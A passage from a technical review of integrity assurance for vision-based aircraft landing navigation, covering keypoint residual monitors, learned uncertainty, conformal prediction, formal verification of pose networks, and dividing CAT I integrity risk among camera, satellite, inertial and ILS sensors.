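Adding keypoints is the obvious remedy, because it increases redundancy without another sensor. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues placed additional keypoints along the runway edges and calculated protection levels 1 km from the threshold. The along-track protection level fell from over 400 m with four keypoints to below 26 m with 30 keypoints. In theory, for n keypoints, the noise term shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2) and the fault term in proportion to n^(−3/4), so the fault term becomes smaller relative to the noise term as n grows.

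These results are for a camera 150 m high, which at that distance is 8.5 degrees above the threshold. The view is almost three times as steep as on a normal 3-degree approach and shows the spacing of the points along the edges more clearly, so the gain on a normal approach would probably be somewhat smaller.

The integrity budget is a bigger problem. Thirty keypoints form 435 pairs, and with the assumed fault probability, the chance that at least two points are faulty is about 4×10⁻⁶. That is within the researchers' budget of 10⁻⁵ but about 20 times the CAT I budget. An algorithm that tests only for single faults can't meet the CAT I budget with more than six keypoints, so scaling up the published value of 26 m by 18 per cent is not enough. The monitor would also have to test every pair.

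With five or more keypoints, the method can allow for two simultaneous faults. The researchers found that this gives higher protection levels than allowing for single faults alone, by a margin that shrinks as keypoints are added. The calculation still treats the faults as independent. If the network follows the wrong painted line, it may misplace every point along one edge, and a list of single and double faults would not include that case.

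### Landmarks as extra satellites

Engineers had combined cameras with RAIM before, but mainly to support satellite navigation. *Vision-Aided RAIM* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) considers LinZhi Airport in Tibet, where mountains can leave only four satellites in view, one fewer than RAIM needs.

Their method treats landmarks on the ground as additional satellites. The camera measures the angles between the lines of sight to three landmarks. The system uses these angles and the surveyed distances between the landmarks to calculate the aircraft's distance to each landmark. Early in the approach, while enough satellites are still visible, the system uses the GPS position to remove constant errors from these distances. It then runs the usual residual test on the corrected distances and the satellite ranges together.

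In simulation, the horizontal protection level fell from 41 m to between 12 and 26 m, and the vertical protection level from 56 m to between 22 and 40 m, depending on image resolution. Landmarks lie below the aircraft and satellites above it, so using both improves the geometry even though the camera's distances are much less accurate than the satellite ranges. The test also detected a 50 m satellite fault in 97.5 per cent of cases, up from 84.3 per cent.

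The simulation covered 100,000 approaches but contained no image processing. Fu and colleagues modeled the camera's errors as Gaussian and assumed that at most one image measurement was faulty. Their test could detect such faults, but they left protection levels that account for them to future work. The initial calibration also links the camera to GPS, because an undetected GPS error during calibration would enter the camera's distances and make them agree with the wrong position.

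According to *Concept for a vision augmented automatic landing system for VTOL*, the C2Land project, led by the Technical University of Braunschweig, used onboard cameras to verify the integrity of the navigation solution that steered the aircraft, and demonstrated this in flights with a light aircraft. Thys and colleagues count these flights among the most advanced demonstrations of vision-based navigation. In *Optical Aircraft Positioning for Monitoring of the Integrated Navigation System*, Hecker, Angermann and colleagues (2019) trace the use of cameras to check other sensors back to the 1960s.

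### The objection that cameras fail differently

The DLR survey *Integrity of Visual Navigation* argues that engineers cannot apply satellite methods to cameras unchanged, because the two kinds of measurement differ in several ways. It criticises vision-aided RAIM in particular for monitoring camera errors only after converting them into artificial ranges, when much of the information about their cause has been lost.

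A satellite signal identifies its source, but a camera system has to match each point in the image to a place on the ground. RAIM represents a fault as an error added to a measurement, but a camera system may measure a point accurately and match it to the wrong place. N points can be matched in up to N! ways (24 for four corners). On a runway, the residual test would catch most wrong matches because the shape would no longer fit. It would not catch a network that selected a parallel runway of the same length and width, because all four corners would fit perfectly. The position would then be wrong by the distance between the runways.

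Biases are also more common in images. The survey reports that sometimes more than half of the extracted features are biased, in which case rejecting the minority makes the result worse. Its example is a conventional corner detector on a chessboard, so the proportion may differ for a network trained on runways. But under the single-fault assumption, even two biased corners out of four are too many for the full-pose monitor.

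Errors also vary with the light, even within one image. The newer work by Valentin and colleagues at least partly addresses this, because their network outputs a separate uncertainty for each corner in each image. According to the survey, networks can do this, but the integrity of these uncertainty estimates is difficult to monitor.

The survey also points out that camera equations are strongly nonlinear. In its simulation with five error-free points, a solver that started from a poor initial guess settled on a wrong pose. The residuals at such a false solution can be almost as small as those at the true one. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues' protection level applies only to the linear approximation near the estimated pose, so it does not cover this failure. The danger should be smaller on an approach, where the last position provides a good initial guess, than when the system starts up or recovers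 from an interruption.

Valentin and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that errors can be correlated. Motion blur, for example, can shift all the corners in the same direction. The residual test gets weaker as the correlation increases, and it may find no misfit when the errors are perfectly correlated. The survey notes that such faults are often easier to detect in the raw image, where a simple test of overall brightness reveals overexposure.

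It therefore proposes monitors at every stage: the brightness values, the feature locations, the matching to ground points and the pose calculation. *Vertiport Navigation Requirements and Multisensor Architecture Considerations for Urban Air Mobility* (2023) adopts this structure for air taxis and allocates a share of the integrity budget to each processing block. But *Integrity Framework of Camera-Based Navigation for Take-Off and Landing at Vertiports* (Zhu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) still describes integrity as the issue that prevents the certification of visual navigation.

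The two positions are closer than they appear. The survey says that RAIM-style tests can detect large measurement biases effectively given enough redundancy, so its objection is to using them alone. In its scheme, the work of Beyer Bruvik and colleagues would be the monitor for feature locations, and the other stages would need their own monitors and shares of the risk budget. The CAT I calculation above gives the corner monitor the whole 2×10⁻⁷ budget, so giving any of it to the other stages would raise the protection levels further.

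### What the Stanford researchers still need

According to Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, a developer using their bounds in operation must establish an upper limit on how often the deployed network misplaces a keypoint and must validate the network's stated uncertainties.

The method does not yet include fault exclusion. The calculation starts from a set of keypoints that has already passed the residual test. If the software first removed a suspicious keypoint, the protection level would have to account for the risk that it removed the wrong one.

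Finally, the researchers want to integrate the monitor into a complete navigation system for approach and landing. So far, it assesses each image separately. At ten images a second, a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁵ per image would produce up to 1.5 false alarms per 1,000 periods of 15 seconds. If each one ended the approach, that would be almost 200 times the continuity risk allowed for CAT I. The complete system would therefore need another source of position to continue safely when an isolated image is rejected.

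## The case for bounds calibrated or proved for the network itself

A satellite-style protection level is only as reliable as its inputs. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume one pixel of noise and a fault probability of 10⁻⁴ per corner, whatever the image shows. A real network may place a corner to within half a pixel in clear air and miss it by 20 pixels when snow hides the runway edge. Some researchers therefore want to derive the bound from the network itself. They train it to predict its own uncertainty, measure its errors on images it was not trained on, or prove limits on its output.

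### Networks that predict their own uncertainty

A network can learn to output a standard deviation σ for each coordinate even though no label in the training data gives the right value. For a coordinate with error e, the training score (the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian) is, apart from a constant,

e² / (2σ²) + log σ

For a single known error, the minimum is at σ² = e². The network doesn't know the error in advance, so the best σ² it can output is the mean squared error over images that look alike. (In the formula that Valentin and colleagues print, the second term is twice as large, which would make every σ about 30 per cent too small. This is probably a misprint, because their network was less overconfident than that.)

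A calibration curve tests whether, for every probability ρ, the true coordinate lies below the predicted ρ-quantile in a share ρ of the images. If it does, a plot of the observed share against ρ follows the diagonal. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated but not much use, so Valentin and colleagues also report sharpness, the typical size of σ. Klushyn and colleagues found their Gaussian uncertainties much better calibrated on landing images than on their other data. They attribute this to the narrow range of views on an approach, so the result may not hold outside that range.

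Calibration curves provide little evidence about the tails of the error distribution. Valentin and colleagues had 1,261 validation images. An error that occurs once in ten million images would almost certainly be absent from that set, and one that occurs once in a thousand would have a 28 per cent chance of being absent. A single occurrence of either would move the curve by about a thousandth of its height.

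In *Data-driven protection levels for camera and 3D map-based safe urban localization*, Gupta and Gao (2021) calculated protection levels for cars in cities from learned uncertainties. Their software starts from an assumed position and uses a 3D map from a laser scanner to calculate the depths expected in the camera's view from there. One network compares these depths with the camera image and outputs the error in the assumed position. A second network outputs the covariance of that error.

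Because a network can predict a small variance for an estimate that is badly wrong, Gupta and Gao run the comparison from 24 random positions near the assumed one. They know the offsets, so each run gives an estimate of the same error, and a wide spread shows that the network is unreliable there. They give little weight to estimates far from the median. The 24 weighted estimates, each with its predicted variance, form a Gaussian mixture. The protection level is the distance that the error exceeds, under this mixture, with the allowed probability of 1 per cent.

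They trained the networks on 11,455 images from six drives in KITTI, a public dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, and tested them on a seventh drive:

| | Sideways | Along the road | Vertical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error beyond protection level, predicted covariance only | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| Error beyond protection level, full method | 1% | 1% | below 1% |
| Average gap between protection level and error, full method | 0.49 m | 0.77 m | 0.38 m |

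The full method met its target risk of 1 per cent, but that is 50,000 times the CAT I figure. When Gupta and Gao set a lower target, either the failure rate did not fall to match or the bounds and false alarms grew considerably. The assumed positions in the test were also artificial: the researchers shifted the true position at random by up to 2 m.

A modest error in σ matters far more when the allowed risk is low. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and the predicted σ is a quarter too small. A bound meant to fail in 1 per cent of cases then fails in 5 per cent. A bound meant to fail once in ten million cases fails about 6 times in 100,000, which is more than 600 times the intended rate.

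Supporters of learned uncertainty can reply that σ separates easy images from hard ones. A fixed noise figure would have to cover the haziest image, so it would make the system unavailable even in clear air. σ can also be combined with a residual test, which can catch some confident mistakes, and a separate calibration on real errors, which can set the multiplier for σ.

### Conformal prediction

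Conformal prediction provides such a multiplier without assuming any shape for the errors. Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026), in *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, describe the split version, which works on a finished network:

1. Set aside n labelled cases that played no part in training.
2. Choose a score for how badly the network missed, such as the error divided by σ, and calculate it for every case.
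3. For an allowed failure probability α, sort the scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounded up, as the threshold τ.
4. For a new image, accept every answer whose score would be no higher than τ.

With 999 cases and α = 0.1, τ is the 900th smallest score. If that score is 2.1, a coordinate with a σ of 0.8 pixels gets a margin of 1.7 pixels on either side. The guarantee is

1 − α ≤ P(the accepted set contains the true answer) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

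where the upper limit requires that no two scores are equal. The proof needs only ranks. If the new case comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. A poor network therefore gets wide margins, but the guarantee still holds. The condition is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint distribution.

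A position bound requires the error bounds on all the keypoints to hold at once, so Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, score each image by its worst keypoint. The score is the largest product of a keypoint's error in pixels and the probability p that the network assigned to the location it chose for that keypoint. The threshold τ on this score gives each keypoint a disk of radius τ/p around the chosen location, and all the true keypoints lie inside their disks with a probability of at least 1 − α.

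The method then finds the set of all poses from which every keypoint would appear inside its disk. The true pose belongs to this set exactly when the true keypoints are in their disks, so a 90 per cent guarantee for the keypoints also holds for the pose. This step needs no linear approximation, unlike the RAIM-style protection level. If no pose fits all the disks, the system can flag the image as untrustworthy.

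Yang and Pavone average poses sampled at random from the set, then calculate a worst-case bound on the average's error. This bound is the closest equivalent to a protection level. *Uncertainty Quantification for Visual Object Pose Estimation* (2025) instead turns the keypoint bounds into an ellipsoid around the pose.

Such worst-case bounds can be wide. With the camera from the earlier examples, suppose each runway corner has a 5-pixel-radius disk at 2 km. The near end of the runway could then be 10 pixels narrower than it appears, and the set would include a pose about 115 m farther away and 10 m higher.

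A team from Airbus and partner institutes in France applied conformal prediction to runway boxes in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. To make each box contain the whole runway, they calibrated a margin for each of the four sides and allowed each side a quarter of the total risk. With α = 0.3, the enlarged boxes contained the whole runway in 74 to 77 per cent of cases, above the guaranteed 70 per cent. Margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side.

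Without the margins, the two detectors had average precision scores of about 97 and 98 per cent. The scores fell to about 1 per cent when the team counted a box as correct only if it also contained the whole runway. Adding the margins raised the scores on this stricter test to between 53 and 57 per cent. The permitted failure rate was three in ten, so this result only demonstrates the method.

### Five million approaches

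The threshold in step 3 exists only if its position in the ranking is no higher than n, which requires

n ≥ 1/α − 1

A risk of 10⁻³ needs at least 999 cases, and the CAT I risk of 2×10⁻⁷ needs at least 4,999,999. With fewer cases, the method accepts every possible answer and the protection level is infinite. With exactly 4,999,999 cases, the threshold for the CAT I risk is the largest score in the collection, so a single wrong label could set the protection level for every aircraft.

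Each case should again be a whole approach, not an image. The score for an approach could be the largest scaled error that lasts longer than the time-to-alert. A million images recorded at ten per second make up fewer than 700 approaches of 150 seconds, which would support a risk of about 1 in 700.

Five million approaches are enough to keep the failure probability within 2×10⁻⁷ only on average over the calibration sets the developer might have collected. For any particular set of that size, there is a 37 per cent chance that the true failure probability is higher. A developer who wants 95 per cent confidence that it is within the limit needs about 15 million approaches.

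The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions, which statisticians call marginal coverage. Suppose a bound fails in 1 per cent of approaches, and low sun affects 2 per cent of approaches. All the failures could occur in low sun, where the bound would then fail half the time. ICAO does not allow safe approaches to offset dangerous ones, so the bound needs conditional coverage, which holds in each condition. The developer can calibrate the bound separately for each runway and type of visibility, but would then need five million approaches for each group.

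A new airport breaks exchangeability, because its approaches resemble each other more than they resemble the calibration data. The developer could treat whole airports as the cases and assume that the new one is exchangeable with them. With 260 airports, the number in LARD 2.0, the lowest failure probability the ranking can then support is 1 in 261, however many images there are of each airport. Similarly, if all the calibration flights took place in summer, their scores give no guarantee for a runway under snow.

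Chenni and colleagues measured how a change in data affects Yang and Pavone's method. They calibrated it on synthetic images from SPEED+, a dataset for estimating the pose of a spacecraft from 11 keypoints, and tested it on real images. Coverage fell well below the guaranteed level. In up to 43.5 per cent of the test images, the method returned a plausible set of poses that did not contain the true one, and nothing in the output would have warned an aircraft's crew of the error.

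Image translation then gave the synthetic calibration images the textures and lighting of real ones without moving the spacecraft, so the labels stayed correct. Silent failures fell to at most 3.3 per cent, and coverage met its target for α of 0.1 and above. This is encouraging for developers of runway systems, who also rely heavily on synthetic images, but these error rates are still far above aviation risk levels.

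The sample-size objection to conformal prediction applies to other methods too. Any 10⁻⁷ bound derived from a few thousand approaches relies on an assumption about errors that nobody has observed. Conformal prediction makes explicit how much data a developer needs to avoid that assumption. At a risk of 10⁻³, that amount is practical to collect, and an operator can keep the data relevant by using the system only at airports and in conditions for which the developer has calibrated it. Other parts of the system must then provide the rest of the risk reduction.

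### Proofs about images

Formal verification avoids sampling. The analyst defines a set of inputs and a limit on the output, and software tries to prove that the network stays within the limit for every input in the set. The software usually calculates a set somewhat larger than the true set of possible outputs. If this larger set is within the limit, so is every possible output. If it isn't, the network may still stay within the limit, but the software has not proved it.

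The difficulty is defining the inputs, because no formula describes every image a camera might record on an approach. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) simplifies the image until a formula exists. Each pixel is 0 or 1, the runway consists of its two edge lines, and an ideal pinhole camera can move in three directions and pitch, but not roll or yaw.

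They write this camera model as a neural network with weights set by hand and divide the possible camera positions and pitch angles into small regions. For each region, they calculate which pixels the runway could occupy. During operation, the software masks out all other pixels and checks whether the remaining lines fit a runway seen from that region. A separate, conventionally trained network then estimates the position. If its estimate lies outside the matching region, the software uses the region's centre instead.

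Santa Cruz and Shoukry prove that the error is at most 4Lδ, where δ is the half-width of a region and L is the largest change in position that a given change in the runway's image coordinates can represent. L grows with distance from the runway. The trained network needs no verification, because the software overrides the network when its output leaves the region.

The proof assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no stray pixels lie close to the real one. A parallel runway violates the first assumption, and a vehicle at the runway edge may violate the second. The image model also leaves out worn paint and lens distortion. The laboratory test used a model runway 20 cm wide and 30 cm long. Its 27 regions covered a 20 cm range of height, a 20 cm range of distance and a narrow range of pitch, with no sideways movement. The calculation took about nine hours. Dividing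 sideways position, roll and yaw into three steps each as well would give 729 regions and take about ten days at the same speed.

*Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024), from Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing, verifies ordinary trained networks on realistic camera images. The networks locate 23 keypoints on a parked airliner. The input set contains every possible blend of one image and altered versions of it, such as copies with a person or vehicle pasted in. The researchers convert the permitted pose error into a tolerance for each keypoint and prove that no blend moves a keypoint beyond its tolerance.

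The smaller network has about 657,000 parameters and takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. If a runway 264 camera pixels tall had to fit into such an image, one network pixel would cover about four camera pixels, or 45 m of range at 2 km. The larger network has 12 million parameters and takes images of 256 × 256 pixels. The software verified about 94 per cent of the larger network's cases, but the image changes covered only squares of 3 × 3 pixels, and each case took between 5 and 26 minutes on average.

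In this method each keypoint has its own tolerance, which has to be small enough for the pose to stay acceptable when all the keypoints are off at once. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, check the keypoints jointly, so a larger error in one is acceptable if the combination does little harm. The table shows the share of cases verified for the small network, with one altered image in which the added object does not cover the airliner:

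| Permitted pose error (rotation; two directions; third direction) | Separate tolerances | Joint check | No failure in 100 random blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10°; 4 m; 20 m | 47.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| 5°; 2 m; 10 m | 0% | 99.0% | 100% |
| 2°; 0.8 m; 4 m | 0% | 71.6% | 100% |
| 1°; 0.4 m; 2 m | 0% | 10.3% | 88.7% |

The joint check is a large improvement, but at the tightest limit it verifies few of the cases that pass random testing. The rates also exclude images on which the network was already too inaccurate before any change, which at the tightest limit were 103 of the 200 images.

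Neither study fully proves the limit on the pose, because both convert pose errors into keypoint errors with a linear approximation. When Luo and colleagues tested extreme keypoint errors within the tolerances, about one in a thousand gave a pose error beyond the loosest limit in the table. Both studies also cover only a small set of variations around each selected image. These sets include brightness changes of up to 2 levels out of 255, much less than a passing cloud can cause, and leave out camera movement. A verified rate of 99 per cent describes these sets, so it is not the probability of a safe approach.

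Verification has the advantage that its assumptions are explicit and other equipment can check some of them. For example, the runway database shows whether an airport has a parallel runway, and a brightness monitor can reject images outside the verified range. Within the verified set, a proof also covers rare combinations of conditions that no test flight would record. The developer must still estimate how often a real approach produces images outside that set. Without further assumptions, showing that this happens on fewer than one approach in five million again takes millions of approaches.

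## The case for dividing the integrity risk among several sensors

A camera system that gives dangerously wrong guidance on one approach in 1,000 is far too unreliable to guide a CAT I approach alone, but it may be good enough as one of two sources if the other is unlikely to be wrong on the same approach. Supporters of dividing the risk split the 2×10⁻⁷ requirement among the camera, satellite navigation, inertial sensors and sometimes ILS, instead of trying to demonstrate it for a neural network. Each developer then has to support a less demanding figure.

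### Cross-checks and fallbacks

Engineers show the division in a risk allocation tree, with the permitted risk for the approach at the top and the failures that could cause the event on the branches below. They add the failure probabilities if any one failure is enough to cause the event, and multiply them if all the failures have to happen together. Multiplying is correct only if the failures are independent.

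In a cross-check, the system compares two positions and stops the approach if they differ too much, so the crew receives misleading guidance only if both positions are wrong and still agree. In a fallback, the system uses one source until it becomes unavailable and then switches to the other, so an error in either source can cause misleading guidance while that source is in use.

Suppose two independent sources each mislead the aircraft on one approach in 10,000 and drop out on one in 100:

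| | Misleading guidance | Loss of guidance |
|---|---|---|
| One source alone | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² |
| Cross-check | at most 10⁻⁸ | about 2×10⁻², plus false alarms |
| Fallback | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

A cross-check improves integrity and worsens continuity, while a fallback improves continuity and leaves integrity unchanged.

A cross-check also has to tolerate the normal errors of both sources. The satellite height in the earlier example has a standard deviation of 1.39 m. If it is compared with the height from a camera that estimates the full pose with one pixel of noise, and two false alarms are allowed in 10,000 tests, the check has to accept differences of up to 31 m at a distance of 5 km. At that distance, a satellite error must be at least 57 m for the check to catch it 99.9 per cent of the time. This minimum falls to 13 m at 2 km and to just under 10 m at the decision height, so the camera can enforce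 the strictest CAT I vertical limit only at the end of the approach.

### Two navigation solutions instead of one

Thys and colleagues work through a risk tree for an airliner on a CAT I approach. The aircraft has a satellite receiver with SBAS corrections, a barometric altimeter, a camera that measures the directions of runway landmarks, and an inertial unit.

The obvious design, a single Kalman filter for all the sensors, would lose guidance only if the satellites and the camera dropped out together. It would also make satellite and camera faults share one integrity budget, because either would affect the same position. For a system without a camera, Thys and colleagues split a budget of 2×10⁻⁷ equally, with 10⁻⁷ for noise and 10⁻⁷ for satellite faults. If camera faults took an equal third share, only 6.7×10⁻⁸ would remain for satellite faults, so adding a less trusted sensor would tighten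 the requirement on the more trusted one.

Simultaneous faults make this worse. Adding the four runway corners to the eight satellites from the earlier examples would raise the probability of two simultaneous faults from about 3×10⁻⁹ to about 9.5×10⁻⁸, almost half the total budget. The filter would have to test for these pairs or use fewer measurements. *Robust GPS-Vision Localization via Integrity-Driven Landmark Attention* (2022) describes a way to select the satellites and visual landmarks that give the best integrity, but the method requires known error bounds for the healthy measurements.

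In *Integrity And Continuity Concepts of a Vision-Integrated Navigation System*, Thys, Macabiau and colleagues proposed running two filters in parallel. The main filter uses the satellites, the inertial unit and the altimeter. The vision filter replaces the satellites with the camera. The aircraft follows the main solution until the system declares the satellite service lost, then switches to the vision solution without telling the crew which one is in use. Because the vision solution is a fallback, its benefit should appear in the continuity budget.

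### What the fallback does for continuity

The tree allows a continuity risk of 8×10⁻⁵ per approach for causes outside the aircraft. Thys and colleagues assume that weather blocks the camera on one approach in 20, a risk of 5×10⁻², and allow another 3×10⁻² for false alarms from the vision monitor. The camera may therefore be unusable on 8 per cent of approaches. Guidance is lost only if the satellites fail too, so the satellite allowance becomes

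8×10⁻⁵ / 8×10⁻² = 10⁻³ per approach

which is 12.5 times looser than before. The camera equipment has a separate allowance of one failure in ten approaches, to cover problems such as water droplets on the lens.

The looser budget also makes the residual test described earlier more practical. Its false alarms were far too frequent for a camera that is the only source of guidance. With the camera as a fallback, they would affect up to 1.5 per cent of approaches, half of the 3 per cent allowance.

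The weather figure is less convincing because it is an average over all approaches. Crews need CAT I guidance most when cloud hides the runway until shortly before the decision height, and a visible-light camera can't see through that cloud either, so it provides no backup. On such an approach, losing satellite guidance ends the descent, and the continuity risk is the full 10⁻³. The design may still comply, because ICAO permits averaging for continuity.

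### What it leaves undone for integrity

Thys and colleagues give each solution the full integrity budget of 2×10⁻⁷ because nobody knows before an approach which solution the aircraft will use. The camera must therefore meet the same limit as if it were the only sensor.

The vision solution is rarely in use, but Thys and colleagues do not claim a looser limit for that reason, which seems right. If the satellites failed on one approach in 1,000, a vision integrity risk of 2×10⁻⁵ would add only 2×10⁻⁸ to the average risk across all approaches. However, ICAO does not let safe approaches offset dangerous ones, and the system can detect when it has switched to vision.

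The article sets aside 4×10⁻⁸ of the vision budget for extreme noise without a fault. The rest covers landmarks that the software finds on the wrong object or matches to the wrong coordinates. The article prints this second share as 1.6×10⁻⁸, which is probably a mistake for 1.6×10⁻⁷, since the two shares should add up to 2×10⁻⁷.

Dividing the share by the fault rate gives the permitted missed-detection probability. Jiang, Li, Song and Shi (2022), who developed protection levels for a filter that combines satellite, inertial and camera measurements, suggested a vision fault probability of 10⁻⁴. Thys and colleagues use a slightly more cautious 1.6×10⁻⁴ per approach:

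| Share for vision faults | Assumed fault rate | Permitted missed-detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6×10⁻⁷ (from the total) | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ |
| 1.6×10⁻⁸ (as printed) | 1.6×10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |

Although the two values differ by a factor of ten, using the stricter one in the earlier four-corner residual test would increase the fault part of the protection level by only about 8 per cent. Even a fault rate of one approach in 100 would increase it by only about 14 per cent if the faults were still single misplaced corners.

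This tolerance does not apply to faults that leave no residual, such as selecting the wrong one of two identical parallel runways. The monitor cannot detect these faults, so they would have to be rarer than 1.6×10⁻⁷ per approach. The assumed fault rate of 1.6×10⁻⁴ provides no evidence that they are that rare.

It is also unclear where a network's mistakes belong in the tree. Thys and colleagues include the case of landmarks on the wrong runway in the branch that the monitor must cover. But they list feature detection errors among equipment failures, which the manufacturer handles through certification and the monitor does not check. For that branch, they assume that a measurement is correct unless a sensor or processor has failed, but a neural network can make mistakes even when the hardware works. Extra cameras help against a dirty lens, but not against a network's mistakes if the same network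 processes all the images.

Accuracy may be a problem even before integrity is considered. In *Accuracy bounds of inertial-vision aircraft guidance during a precision approach* (2025), a similar system met the CAT I accuracy requirements when satellite navigation remained available up to the final approach. During long outages, the camera reduced the inertial drift, but not always enough to meet the requirements.

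### Adding ILS: the VISION project

With two sources, the system can detect a disagreement but can't tell which source is wrong. A third source can help identify it. ILS is a good candidate because it uses different signals from satellite navigation and has its own ground monitors. The European-Japanese VISION project combined GPS, ILS and a camera. Grof, Bauer and colleagues explain in *Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft with IMU-Camera Data Fusion* that the aim was to keep the approach acceptably safe when any of the three performed poorly.

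The project's final report, CORDIS's *Validation of Integrated Safety-enhanced Intelligent flight cONtrol*, describes navigation filters that also detected faults and computed protection levels. The K50, an unmanned aircraft, flew with a single-camera system and a stereo system to test the cameras and the real-time image processing. The researchers evaluated the filters only in simulation, partly with recorded sensor data. The flights therefore do not show how the combined system behaves when its own output steers the aircraft.

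If sensors rely on mismatched references, the result can look like a sensor error even when every sensor works perfectly. In simulations by Grof and colleagues, a filter combined inertial measurements with the two near runway corners and the runway's vanishing point. It settled within 10 to 15 seconds, but its height estimate stayed about 2 m too high, even in runs without sensor noise. The aircraft simulation and the image generator used different models of the Earth's shape.

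### The camera as a monitor: C2Land

The German C2Land project used cameras to cross-check the satellite position. TU Braunschweig's *Safe landings without navigation aids on the ground* (2019) explains that an autopilot may follow satellite guidance only down to 200 ft unless the airport has suitable ground equipment. The satellite position is usually accurate enough below that height, but nothing on board can confirm it. C2Land's visible-light and infrared cameras were meant to confirm it until touchdown.

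*Dual-camera vision system designed to allow automatic landings at small airfields*, from Vision Systems Design, describes a system that compares the optical position with the satellite position. If they differ too much, the system warns the pilot, abandons the landing and climbs. A camera error alone can therefore cause an unnecessary missed approach, but not a landing in the wrong place. This comparison suits a neural network much better than the fallback does, because the camera's failure rate is multiplied by that of the satellites.

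*Automatic Landing Tested in DA42* (AIN, 2019) reports that the research aircraft, a modified Diamond DA42, first landed automatically on 30 November 2016, without the cameras. The first automatic landing with vision followed on 21 May 2019 at Wiener Neustadt in Austria. A safety pilot lowered the landing gear and flaps and applied the brakes. The flights showed that the equipment works together on a real aircraft, but the researchers had not been able to test it at night or in severe fog. Demonstration landings also can't show how often the comparison would miss a satellite error.

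Most of the image processing was conventional. TU Braunschweig's *Optically aided autonomous landing of eVTOLs and fixed-wing aircraft* describes edge detection followed by geometric rules, although the team has also trained neural networks to find runways. The flights are therefore stronger evidence for the architecture than for learned perception.

One of the project's methods blended the visible and infrared images into one before calculating the position. GPS World's *Research Roundup* reports that this gave sufficient availability on recorded data from two flight campaigns. However, blending leaves only one optical position, so one camera can no longer be used to check the other.

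### Where the sensors depend on each other

Sensor failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent, and sensors that measure different things can still rely on the same information. ESA's *GNSS/non-GNSS Sensor Fusion for Resilience* (2021) lists the external dependencies of aircraft sensors. An inertial unit needs a starting point, a barometric altimeter needs the right pressure setting, and a radio altimeter needs a terrain database to turn height above ground into a position.

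The camera and the satellite receiver both rely on the runway database, but some database errors affect only one of them. If the published coordinates place the runway 10 m too far left, the camera's calculated position also shifts by 10 m, while the satellite position doesn't. A cross-check would reveal this difference, but not an error in the intended path. If the database gives a descent angle of 2.8 degrees instead of 3, both sources will show the aircraft on the path when it is 7 m too low at 2 km. Their positions will also match if the system has loaded the entry for the wrong runway and the camera looks for that runway.

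Both of Thys and colleagues' solutions use the same inertial unit, so its failure could disable both at once. The analyst therefore has to count that failure separately rather than include it in the product of the satellite and camera loss probabilities. After a smaller inertial fault, satellite measurements keep correcting the main position. But if the camera solution takes its attitude from the inertial unit, even a small pitch error can shift it by several metres, and the backup would already be wrong when the aircraft switched to it. Hiba, Gáti and Manecy (2021), in *Optical Navigation Sensor for Runway Relative Positioning of Aircraft during Final Approach*, avoid this dependence with a runway detector that needs no inertial input, which they tested in flight.

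C2Land's cameras also depend on satellite navigation for their time stamps, which let the system compare both positions at the same moment. A fault in the satellite time could therefore affect the images used to check the satellite position.

The search area in the image is harder to keep independent of other sensors because sharing information has a clear benefit. Thys and colleagues suggest using an external position estimate to narrow the search, which should prevent the software from mistaking many other objects for the runway. But if that estimate comes from satellite navigation and is wrong, the software may search around a taxiway and mistake it for the runway. Narrowing the search this way therefore reduces camera faults but makes the remaining ones more likely to coincide with satellite faults.

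Kraïem and colleagues recognised this problem. Their software uses one GPS position to find the runway, then tracks it from image to image without GPS. To stop the tracker from drifting, however, the software periodically compares the search area with the one expected from the filter's position, and resets the search if they differ too much. An error in the filter can therefore move the search area, and the resulting camera measurement feeds back into the filter.

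In simulated Boeing 747 landings at Toulouse, the sideways error had a standard deviation of about 0.1 m. The vertical error averaged 0.8 m, with a standard deviation of 0.7 m. These are good results, but the simulator supplied the exact aircraft position in place of GPS, so the landings could not show what happens when the search starts in the wrong place.

A filter can also carry an old fault forward after the faulty sensor stops supplying data. Suppose a slowly growing satellite error has left the estimated velocity wrong by 0.3 m/s when the satellite signals are lost. Without correction, the position error grows by another 18 m in the next minute. The camera could correct it, but many filters reject measurements that are far from the predicted position, so they might discard the correct ones. Keeping satellite data out of the vision filter prevents this only if the filter's starting point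 came from another source. The GPS calibration in Fu and colleagues' method creates the same weakness.

Even without a fault, a filter's errors persist from one moment to the next, so treating each measurement as independent evidence makes the error bound too small. *High-Integrity Modeling of Nonstationary Noise Processes for GNSS/INS Integration* derives bounds for such errors in combined satellite and inertial systems, including errors whose statistics change over time. A filter that includes a camera would need comparable models for image errors, such as those caused by a low sun, which can last as long as the sun stays low.

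### How small the common causes must be

Suppose the satellite position is dangerously wrong, with no alert from its own monitor, on one approach in 10,000. The camera would independently fail to reveal the error on one such approach in 1,000. The product is 10⁻⁷, within the CAT I limit of 2×10⁻⁷. Now add a common cause, such as a badly placed search area, that defeats both on one approach in 100,000:

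| | Camera misses 1 in 1,000 | Camera misses 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Common cause | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | 1.01×10⁻⁵ | 1.001×10⁻⁵ |

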